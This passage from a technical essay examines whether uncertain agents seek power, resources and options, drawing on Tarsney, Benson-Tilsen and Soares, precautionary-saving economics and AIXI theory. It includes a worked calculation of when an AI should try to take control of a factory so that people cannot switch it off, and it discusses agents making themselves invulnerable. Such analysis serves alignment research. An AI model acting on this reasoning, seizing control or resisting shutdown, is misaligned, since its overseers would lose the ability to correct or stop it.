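If L(s) includes L(t), the best lottery in L(t) is also in L(s), so s is at least as good as t for every goal. To show that s is strictly better for some goals, take a lottery that is in L(s) but not in L(t). With three outcomes, we can draw the set of all lotteries as a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. Since L(t) has no dents or holes, a straight line can separate it from the extra lottery. Lotteries with the same expected utility also lie on a straight line, so some utility function ranks the extra lottery above everything in L(t). Small changes to that function don't alter the ranking, and every range of utility functions has positive probability, so the agent has some chance of strictly preferring s.

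Suppose L(t) lies in the interior of L(s). Then from s the agent can reach the best lottery in L(t) and every lottery close to it. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can improve on that best lottery by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The result is still in L(s), so s is strictly better than t.

Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because the additional lotteries may not change anyone's choice. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first of those for going down, so going down gives more power. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second, and these two preferences are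 equally likely. The extra lottery, (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

Permuted interiority makes an agent more likely to choose the more powerful situation, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose t offers only the lottery (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), while s offers every lottery that gives the first outcome a probability of at most 0.5. Swapping the first two outcomes puts t's lottery inside L(s), the set of lotteries s offers, but an agent that wants only the first outcome still chooses t.

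A certain outcome lies at a corner of the triangle, so it is never inside another set of lotteries in Tarsney's sense. So neither interiority relation can rank survival above a shutdown whose outcome the agent knows for certain. Tarsney argues that inclusion often can rank survival higher, because an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. He admits that this takes some idealisation. An agent that can't predict the effects of its own continued presence may have no plan that reproduces that lottery.

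### What ignorance does to the set

An agent that learns nothing before it acts must use the same plan in every world. If it first learns which world it is in, it can use a different plan in each, but it can also still use the same plan everywhere. Learning therefore removes none of the lotteries available to it, as Tarsney notes about free information in general. By the inclusion relation, not knowing the dynamics can reduce an agent's power but never increase it.

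Suppose a robot faces three doors to three rooms and chooses a door using a sign that may be wrong. Whichever room it aims for, it enters that room with probability q and each of the other two with probability (1 − q)/2. The lotteries it can reach form a triangle with the same centre as the triangle of all lotteries over the three rooms, but with sides (3q − 1)/2 times as long.

| Accuracy of sign | Length of sides, compared with the full triangle |
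|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0 |

The triangle for an accuracy of 0.6 lies inside the one for 0.8, so every robot that isn't indifferent between the rooms prefers the more accurate sign. Gathering information about the dynamics can therefore increase an agent's power in Tarsney's strongest sense, but only if the agent doesn't already know them. In Gallow's model, looking was best for only 58% of desires because the agent might care whether it looked, whereas Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome, which here is the room.

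Tarsney adds that an agent will accept some risk to reach a position that is better by interiority. Suppose the robot can exchange a sign that is 60% accurate for one that is 80% accurate, but might break down on the way, which is as bad as reaching its least favourite room. If its utilities for the rooms are 1, 0 and 0, it should accept any risk below 25%. If they are 1, 0.9 and 0, it should accept at most about 12%, because it has less to gain from finding the right door. The better sign is worth some risk in both cases, but how much depends on the robot's goals.

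### Power that cannot be ranked

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes and must choose between two kinds of control. It can remove one outcome, leaving the other two at probability 1/2 each, or raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove one outcome | Raise one outcome to 3/5 |
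|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent with the first set of utilities is easy to please, as Tarsney puts it, and mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome. An agent with the second set is hard to please and wants the best chance of the one good outcome. A distribution of goals can consist almost entirely of either kind and still meet all of Tarsney's conditions, as long as it gives some small probability to every other kind of goal. Without knowing more about the distribution, we can't say which kind of control an agent is more likely to choose.

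Orbit counts don't help decide between removing an outcome and making one more likely. If the utilities are 1, m and 0, removing an outcome is worth (1 + m)/2 and making one more likely is worth 3/5 + m/5, so removal is better when m is above 1/3. Either can be applied equally to any of the three outcomes, so for a given m, all six ways of assigning the utilities favour the same choice.

We could still measure power numerically. One measure that Tarsney considers is the average, over every set of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent can give to that set. This gives about 0.69 for removing an outcome and 0.65 for raising one. But agents that are hard to please would still choose the second, lower-scoring option, so the measure doesn't predict their behaviour.

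### Counting the items on a menu

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three conditions: all menus with a single item offer the same freedom, a menu of two items offers more than either item alone, and adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which offers more. They proved that anyone who accepts these conditions must rank menus by the number of items, which they called a "naive principle".

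We can prove this by replacing one item at a time. If {a} and {b} offer the same freedom, so do {a, c} and {b, c}. This lets us turn any menu into any other of the same size without changing how much freedom it offers. And since {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, adding the same items to both shows that each extra item increases freedom.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the condition on menus with one item. If we keep that condition and weaken the other two, freedom still depends only on the number of items, though it may stop increasing beyond some size or not increase at all. Critics of the condition, including the economist Amartya Sen, object that it ignores how good the items are. Foster adapts an example of Sen's in which counting ranks a menu of three items that everyone likes equally with a menu of three that everyone dislikes.

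Foster instead considers every preference the agent might turn out to have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if, for each of those preferences, its best item is at least as good as the other's best. If any preference is possible, one menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains everything on the other. This is very close to Tarsney's inclusion relation, and it also leaves most pairs of menus unranked because neither menu contains the other.

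Foster shows that counting items is one way to fill these gaps. He takes another from Arrow, which is to give each preference a probability and average the utility of the best item, as Kreps did. If all orderings of the items are equally likely, this method can also reduce to counting. Counting is therefore a reasonable default when we know nothing about an agent's preferences and the agent can get any item it picks.

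Counting options works less well when the options are lotteries. Three unmarked doors could count as three options or as one, and an agent that can randomise usually has infinitely many lotteries. We could instead measure the area of the set of lotteries available to the agent. An agent that can remove one of three rooms has a quarter of the full triangle of lotteries available, and a sign with an accuracy of 2/3 gives it the same area. If utilities are independent uniform draws, each is better for half of goals. But a robot that wants only one room prefers the sign, which gives it a 2/3 chance of reaching that room instead of 1/2, while a robot that only wants to avoid one room prefers to remove it. The area predicts behaviour here only because the uniform distribution makes the two kinds of robot equally common.

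### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks his incompleteness result matters less for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can reach every lottery, so no other situation could serve any goal better. He adds that expected utility changes smoothly with the set of available lotteries, so nearly absolute power should be nearly as attractive.

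We can test this with the robot's sign. If the robot can either remove one room or follow a sign with accuracy q, and the rooms have utilities 1, m and 0, the sign is better when m is below 2 − 1/q. If the utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution and q is at least 1/2, the sign is better for a fraction 2 − 1/q of goals.

| Accuracy of sign | Share of goals that favour the sign |
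|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |

When the sign's accuracy is between 0.5 and 1, neither set of lotteries contains the other. Exceptions become rarer as the sign approaches perfect accuracy, but they don't disappear. At an accuracy of 0.95, robots with m above 0.95 would still choose to remove a room, but they would gain at most 0.025, so a small change in their prospects could alter their choice.

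This sort of power requires knowledge as well as means. A robot with keys to all three rooms but no idea which door leads where can reach only the lottery at the centre of the triangle. Any sign with an accuracy above 1/3 would give it more power by the interiority relation, even with the same keys. Vast resources would give an agent near-absolute power only if it also knew how to use them to produce nearly any outcome it wanted.

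Whether an agent should seek power also depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. Suppose success would guarantee its best outcome, worth 1, and failure its worst, worth 0. It should try only if its probability of success exceeds the expected utility of its present position. An agent that can already expect 0.6 should not try if it thinks it has an even chance of success, whether that estimate reflects known odds or ignorance of how the world would respond. Tarsney leaves open how often agents with unknown goals would take such a gamble. He expects power-seeking to be harder to predict in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and trying to get more is often dangerous.

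## Does uncertainty make an agent gather more resources?

An agent can use resources such as energy, money and spare parts in many different plans. Having more of them often widens the range of lotteries it can reach, which is power in Tarsney's sense. But gathering them takes time or effort the agent could have spent on its goal. Turner and colleagues proved theorems about options, and only conjectured that the results extend to resources. Thorstad adds that preserving options may not require taking resources from people. As Gallow argues, an agent that disempowered humanity could lose options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

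### A universe of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. Its universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Those actions change the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states.

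Suppose the agent doesn't care about the state of one region. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions there that returns any resources it needs and produces more. If an optimal strategy leaves enough resources idle to start a cheap lunch, adding the cheap lunch doesn't lower the agent's utility, so some optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If those resources also let the agent get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy takes some. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds any difference the region's state could make to its utility.

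In the paper's main example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to produce a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it doesn't care about a region of 100 bits, and there are at least 100 zeros in the regions it does care about. It will burn at least 99 of the 100 bits, because each one provides the energy to turn another of those zeros into a 1. If there were only two such zeros, it would need to burn only two bits. The theorems guarantee that the agent takes something from the region, but the amount depends on how much it can use.

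Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful AI with no preferences about people would leave the Earth alone only if the Earth's resources weren't worth collecting, even though there is more energy in space. They think it implausible that these resources wouldn't be worth collecting, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Tarsney objects that a model with such specific rules about regions and resources gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

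The agent in the model also knows exactly what each action will do, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge makes it "more or less omniscient". Suppose instead that it can use its one unit of energy to build a solar panel, which will produce two units if the region is sunny and none if it is dark. There are plenty of equally important zeros elsewhere, so each unit of energy is worth the same to the agent. An agent that knows whether the region is sunny builds the panel only if it is. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of p expects 2p units from the panel, so it builds if p is above one half. Depending on its prior, ignorance can lead it to build a useless panel or to pass up a good one.

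A simpler argument is that gaining resources can't make an agent worse off, because an agent that gains new plans can still use its old ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the new plans may be no better, and that the argument assumes the agent gives up nothing to get the resource. In practice, gathering takes time and may provoke other agents to respond. The agent in the model of regions cares only about the final state, so a delay doesn't reduce its utility. To see how uncertainty affects gathering, we need a model in which gathering more leaves the agent with less now.

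### Saving for an uncertain income

Economists have studied this trade-off in people's decisions about saving. Precautionary saving is the extra amount a person saves because the future is uncertain. Uncertain future income raises saving if marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, is a convex function of consumption. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) credits this basic condition to Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) and Sandmo's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (1970).

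Suppose an agent has an income of 1 now and will have either 0.5 or 1.5 later, with equal probability. There is no interest. If it saves s, its expected utility is

u(1 − s) + E[u(y + s)],

where y is its later income. At the best s, a little more consumption is worth as much now as it is on average later:

u′(1 − s) = E[u′(y + s)].

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so the condition becomes

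1/(1 − s) = ½ [1/(0.5 + s) + 1/(1.5 + s)].

This simplifies to s² + s = 1/8, which gives s ≈ 0.11. If the later income were certain to be 1, the agent would save nothing.

The table compares this agent with two others that also dislike risk. The middle columns show their marginal utilities if they save nothing.

| Utility | Marginal utility now | Average marginal utility later | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
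| log c | 1 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| c − c²/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c − c³/12 | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.06 |

The first agent saves because its marginal utility rises much more when income is low than it falls when income is high. In the second row, utility is quadratic, so marginal utility is a straight line and the two changes cancel out. In the third row, marginal utility is concave, and the agent borrows.

The second agent is risk-averse but not prudent, in the sense Gollier and colleagues also used. Kimball measures a risk's effect on saving by the certain loss of later income that would change saving by the same amount. For small risks, this loss is about half the variance of income multiplied by absolute prudence. For the logarithmic agent, the formula happens to be exact here, giving a loss of 0.225. An agent certain to receive 0.775 later would save half the difference between its two incomes, which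 is again 0.11.

### When the resource itself may not work

In this example the agent doesn't know how much it will need its savings, but it knows what they will return. An agent that doesn't know its environment may be unsure of both. Sandmo shows why this distinction matters by comparing two economists who seem to disagree. Kenneth Boulding expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than one with a safe job, while Alfred Marshall thought that people in earlier times saved little because others might take what they had saved. Boulding was discussing uncertain income, while Marshall was discussing uncertain returns, which give someone who saves more also more to lose.

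Suppose the agent now has 2 units and no later income, and each unit it saves will become either 0.5 or 1.5 units, with equal probability. If R is this return, the agent maximises u(2 − s) + E[u(Rs)], so at the best s

u′(2 − s) = E[R u′(Rs)].

Let the agent have constant relative risk aversion a, which means that its marginal utility is c⁻ᵃ. Substituting this and rearranging gives

s/(2 − s) = (E[R¹⁻ᵃ])^(1/a).

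If a is 1 (the logarithmic case), the right side is 1 and the agent saves exactly 1 unit. If a is 1/2, the average of √R is 0.966. Squaring it gives 0.933, so s is 0.97. If a is 2, the average of 1/R is 4/3, whose square root is 1.155, so s is 1.07.

| Relative risk aversion | Saving if the return is certain to be 1 | Saving if it is 0.5 or 1.5 | Certain return with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
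| 1/2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.75 |

All three agents have convex marginal utility and would save more if their income were uncertain, but only one saves more here. The quadratic agent, which didn't change its saving when its income was uncertain, now saves 0.89 instead of 1. Janiak and Rojas King (2024) likewise find in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?* that prudence doesn't guarantee precautionary saving when people are unsure what their money will buy.

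The last column helps explain the result. Not knowing the return has the same effect on saving as knowing that the resource has become less useful. A driver whose car starts using more fuel might buy more to make the same journeys, or drive less and buy less. Similarly, the agent with a risk aversion of 2 saves more because it badly wants to avoid having very little later, while the agent with a risk aversion of 1/2 saves less. In Epstein's savings model, the prospect of learning the return had the opposite effects, because information makes savings more useful.

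An agent may also be able to choose which resource to gather. Selden and Wei (2024), in *Precautionary Saving and Capital Risk*, study people who can hold both a safe asset and a risky one. Buying more of the risky asset can increase their risk, so Selden and Wei count only extra saving in the safe asset as precautionary. They find that when the risky asset becomes riskier, some people save so much less that they hold less of the safe asset too. An agent that doubts whether an unfamiliar fuel will work could switch to a familiar one or lose interest in the journey.

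### Agents that add up rewards

An agent in an MDP maximises expected return, so it has no risk aversion towards the total. If every unit of a resource always brings the same reward, uncertainty about future supplies has no effect on how much it gathers, provided the average stays the same. But a resource is rarely equally useful at every level. Let V(x) be the optimal value of having a stock of x, and let each unit gathered now reduce the return by c. If y is the amount that the agent will gain or lose by chance, and V is smooth and concave, the agent should gather g units, where

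c = E[V′(g + y)].

This is the saver's condition with V in place of utility. Uncertainty about y makes the agent gather more if V′ is convex and less if V′ is concave. The agent only adds up its rewards, so the shape of V comes from the environment.

V may not be smooth. Suppose the delivery robot needs 10 units of charge to reach the workshop, and any further charge is useless. It finds an unfamiliar charger that is equally likely to add 2 units or drain 2. With 9 units it should use the charger, because otherwise it is certain to fail, but with 11 it should leave the charger alone, because it already has enough.

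The robot may instead know how much charge it has but not how much it needs. Suppose a delivery earns 1 and the route uses 8 or 12 units of charge with equal probability. The table shows how many units the robot gathers on average.

| Return lost per unit gathered | Knows the route | Unsure, cannot recharge on the way | Unsure, can recharge after 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
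| 0.09 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

When the penalty for charging is low, a robot that can't recharge and is unsure of the route gathers enough charge for the longer one. At a higher penalty, 12 units would subtract 1.08 from its reward, which is more than the delivery adds, and 8 units would subtract 0.72 for an even chance of success. The unsure robot therefore stays at home, while a robot that knows the route still makes the trip if the route is the shorter one.

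A robot that can recharge sets out in either case. At 0.09 per unit, its expected return is 1 − 0.72 − 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.10. If the route turns out to be the longer one, the robot has already spent 0.72, but it continues because the reward of 1 exceeds the remaining 0.36. It gathers 10 units on average, compared with 4 for a robot that knows the route and so never starts the longer trip.

The danger of running out of resources can make an agent either cautious or reckless. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose rewards add to a budget and who must stop when it reaches zero. In one example, an agent with a budget of 1 can flip a silver coin, which always pays 1, or a gold coin, which is equally likely to win or lose 10. The agent can't lose more than its budget of 1, so the gold coin is a better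 gamble for it than the coin's average payoff of zero suggests.

| Rounds left | Expected final budget if silver first | Expected final budget if gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.875 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 |

The agent should gamble with three rounds left but play safe with ten, when it has more to lose by being forced to stop. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest expected reward. One limitation they list is that the agents in their model know the dynamics.

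Suppose instead that the gold coin either wins every time or loses every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. One flip would reveal which kind of coin it is. With T rounds left, the agent can flip the gold coin at once, which gives it an expected final budget of

½(1 + 10T) = 5T + 0.5.

It could also flip the silver coin ten times first, which would raise its budget to 11 and let it survive a loss. Its expected final budget is then

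½(10T − 89) + ½(T − 10) = 5.5T − 49.5.

Building up this reserve is better if more than 100 rounds remain. An agent that already knew the gold coin always won would flip it immediately. Here, ignorance gives the agent a reason to gather resources before it experiments, but only if it has enough time afterwards to make up for the delay.

### Resources as hedges

Resources can also make up for a lack of knowledge by allowing repeated attempts. Suppose one of ten doors leads to the workshop, and the robot uses one unit of charge each time it tries a door. It has to do all its charging before it starts. A robot that knows the right door needs only one unit. For a robot that can't tell the doors apart, each of the first ten units adds 0.1 to its chance of success, so the first unit is less valuable than it is to the informed robot and the next nine are more valuable. If gathering a unit reduces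 the return by 0.05, the uninformed robot should gather ten. If gathering a unit reduces the return by 0.2, it should gather none, while the informed robot should still gather one.

A resource that works in every possible world is a hedge, because the agent can rely on it without knowing which world it is in. Suppose the workshop door is equally likely to have a mechanical or an electronic lock, and opening it earns 1. The robot can bring a tool that opens only one kind of lock, a heavier universal tool that reduces its return by 0.2, or money to buy a single-lock tool on the way, which reduces its return by 0.1.

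| What the robot brings | Knows the lock | Will see the lock before buying | Must buy without seeing the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for one lock | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Universal tool | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Money | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The robot that knows the lock should take the matching tool. An unsure robot should take money if it will see the lock in time to buy the right tool, and the universal tool if it won't. Money has many uses, but it helps an unsure robot only if the robot finds out what to buy. Waiting for information likewise helps only if the robot learns something, whereas the universal tool is useful even if the robot learns nothing.

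The universal tool is worth 0.8 in every column, so uncertainty about the lock doesn't increase its value. Uncertainty makes it the best choice by reducing the value of the more specialised alternatives. If the robot also needed a charged battery for every lock, it would get one whether or not it knew which lock it faced.

A resource is also a hedge only if it is safe to have in every possible world. If guards will stop any robot carrying a universal tool with probability r, the tool is worth 0.8 − r. A robot that doesn't know which lock it faces, and won't see the lock before choosing a tool, should then take a tool for one lock if r is above 0.3.

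## How do traps and the choice of prior change the answer?

If the guards only confiscate the universal tool, the robot loses one delivery, but if they dismantle the robot, it loses every later delivery too. An agent that doesn't know its environment can fall into a trap like this while trying to learn or to gain resources.

### One untried action

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has one action it has never tried. The action leads to 1.2 per step for ever with probability 1 − p, and to nothing for ever with probability p. The agent's present position is worth 1/(1 − γ), and trying the action is worth 1.2(1 − p)/(1 − γ). It should therefore try the action only if

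1.2(1 − p) > 1, or p < 1/6.

If the agent can undo a mistake, a bad result means one step without reward and then 1 per step again. Trying the action is then better if 1.2(1 − p) + γp > 1, or p < 0.2/(1.2 − γ).

| Discount rate γ | Highest acceptable p if the agent can undo a mistake | Highest acceptable p if the mistake is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 17% |

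If an agent can undo every mistake, exploring only takes time, so a patient agent should try almost anything. But patience doesn't change how much risk of a trap the agent should accept, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain.

An agent that knew the result in advance would take the action whenever the result was good. If the probability p of a bad result is 0.3, the unsure agent never takes the action, although an informed agent would take it 70% of the time. If p is 0.1, the unsure agent always takes it, although an informed agent would refuse 10% of the time. The unsure agent should therefore be willing to wait for a safe test that reveals the result. When p is 1/6, knowing the result in advance would raise its average reward from 1 to about 1.17 per step, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, it should accept up to 15 steps without any reward to get that information.

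Uncertainty about the environment can count against seeking power, because seizing control may itself be an untried action. An AI system that has never tried to take over a factory doesn't know whether people would notice and switch it off for good. If success would raise its reward by a fifth, it should leave the factory alone whenever it thinks the chance of failure is more than one in six.

But caution discourages the agent from seeking power only if the attempt is riskier than going without power, and the agent's present position may also be risky. Suppose people will switch it off with a probability of 1% after each step unless it takes control. With γ at 0.99, staying as it is would be worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, instead of 100. Taking control is worth 120(1 − p), so the agent should try if p is below 58%.

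Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes traps by assuming that environments are ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that algorithms designed on this assumption may fail catastrophically in real environments. The assumption also removes much of the reason to protect options, because, as Turner and colleagues' bound on POWER implies, a patient agent loses little by being in the wrong state if it can quickly move to the right one.

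### AIXI

How likely a trap seems to an agent depends on its prior. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the standard model of an agent whose prior excludes as little as possible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

In AIXI's mixture of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, environment ν has the prior weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. If a stands for the agent's actions and e for the observations and rewards it receives, its predictions come from the mixture

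ξ(e|a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e|a).

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is Bayes-optimal by definition because it follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. It solves the same kind of problem as a Bayes-adaptive robot without assuming that its environment is an MDP.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. This matters little for pure prediction, because changing the language changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no similar guarantee against a bad choice of language.

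### Priors that lock in behaviour

Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays nothing for ever once it deviates. They then define a new mixture,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, both parts make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. The agent always gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε).

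Suppose the highest possible value is 1. Deviating from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε) from it. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε at 0.05, it is 95% sure that any deviation leads into a trap. If π is to do nothing and the agent expects 0.3 from that, it will do nothing, even if another action would earn it 1. It could discover its mistake only by deviating, which it thinks is too dangerous.

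Leike and Hutter call a prior dogmatic if it makes an agent expect disaster whenever it departs from a particular policy. In their example, an agent receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. One could also build a dogmatic prior around a policy of seizing every available resource. The agent would then seize resources because it expected disaster if it stopped. We therefore can't tell whether a Bayes-optimal agent will seek power without knowing something about its prior.

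Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. Requiring programs to translate easily between the new language and a reference language doesn't exclude them when π is simple. With ε at 0.05, the dogmatic language needs only 5 extra bits to run programs from the original one. Translation in the other direction requires a description of π, which is short if π is "do nothing". The problem also extends beyond AIXI's particular mixture. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a much more probable twin that punishes deviation from π.

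A dogmatic prior works because the agent believes in traps, whether or not its environment contains any. Two kinds of agent escape this problem. An agent that cares only about its next reward cannot be deterred by the threat of a later disaster. For an agent that considers only ergodic MDPs, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible one as the agent plans further ahead.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes all policies equally good for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. With two buttons, the prior works as if a new hidden coin toss at each step decided whether to swap their effects. Pressing a button teaches the agent nothing about what it will do next time, so the agent can never learn how to use its options and has no reason to preserve them.

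A Bayes-optimal agent with a much more ordinary prior may also stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it will always give 0. With γ at 0.9, trying the second action once at the start and staying with it if it gives a reward is worth 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455 per step, so the agent stops trying, although it may be missing a reward twice as large as the one it gets.

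### Agents that never stop exploring

One response is to make the agent explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from wherever it has ended up. AIXI doesn't meet this standard. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that no deterministic policy can meet the strong version, which requires the shortfall itself to approach zero. The weak version requires only that the average shortfall over time approach zero.

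Under both versions, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotically optimal agents tend to end up in this position. Their "No Heaven" assumption is that the agent has found no course of action that keeps its value close to the maximum for ever. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will eventually either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could follow a computable plan with at least a fixed chance of causing the event. Applied to the agent's own destruction, the result means that the agent will eventually either perish or lose the ability to destroy itself.

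The proof depends on the range of environments in which the agent must succeed. Suppose the agent tries some plan only ten times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experience in both environments, so it would also stop after ten attempts in the second one and keep missing the maximum reward. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep repeating every such plan forever, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

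One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he never found out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. It keeps trying all its options until one of them eliminates the rest, so it doesn't preserve them.

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction as incapacitated, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. This description is usually reasonable, but they accept that destruction could become inaccessible for other reasons. For example, an agent that had made itself invulnerable would also satisfy the theorem. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only dangers that the agent could bring about in a positive share of its time steps.

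Kim and Lee propose an agent, AIQI, that takes random actions at a fixed rate forever, and prove that its performance can be made as close to optimal as its designers like. But if a short sequence of actions that could destroy it stays available, AIQI will eventually perform that sequence by chance.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The method is safe only if the mentor also avoids the dangerous actions.

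### How AIXI models its own death

Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

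L = 1 − Σ ξ(e | history, action),

where the sum runs over all possible next observations and rewards. They prove that an agent that maximises value treats death in this sense exactly like a state it can never leave and in which its reward is always zero.

Whether death's reward of zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if it can earn anything by living. If all rewards are negative, the same agent will seek death. If we subtract 2 from every reward in the example of the untried action, the agent earns −1 per step, and success would give it −0.8. If failure means death, which is still worth 0, the agent should try the action whatever p is, and the action becomes more attractive as p rises. Subtracting a constant from every reward ordinarily doesn't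 change an agent's choices, because it also lowers the reward in the trap.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way.

AIXI also learns about death in a lopsided way. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a machine is harmless and that it kills its user one time in ten. If the agent survives 20 uses, the probability that the machine is dangerous falls to

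0.9²⁰/(1 + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 11%,

so the agent puts the risk of the next use at about 1%. This is a sound inference, because most agents with this prior that survive 20 uses do have a harmless machine. But if the machine is dangerous, the risk is still 10%, and further use can never correct the agent's estimate upwards. The only result that would count in favour of the dangerous version is the agent's death.

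Martin and colleagues prove that, along the sequence of actions AIXI actually takes, its estimated chance of death falls to zero even if the true chance does not. Such an agent can therefore become careless about risks it has survived. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, are fatal, because it never tries them and so never gets evidence that they are safe.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the missing probability could represent ignorance just as well as death, since a program that stops making predictions leaves open what happens next. An agent can act on this ignorance by assuming the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as the death interpretation, so AIXI's apparent fear of death could also be pessimism about what it can't predict.

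The two interpretations can favor different actions if the lowest possible reward is above zero. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the agent's observations before the agent receives the reward. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t), so always playing safe is worth 1. If missing observations mean death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, and the agent should play safe. If they mean only that the agent can't predict its reward, which is always at least 1, always taking the risk is worth at least 4/3, and the agent should take the risk.

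### Do universal agents seek options for their own sake?

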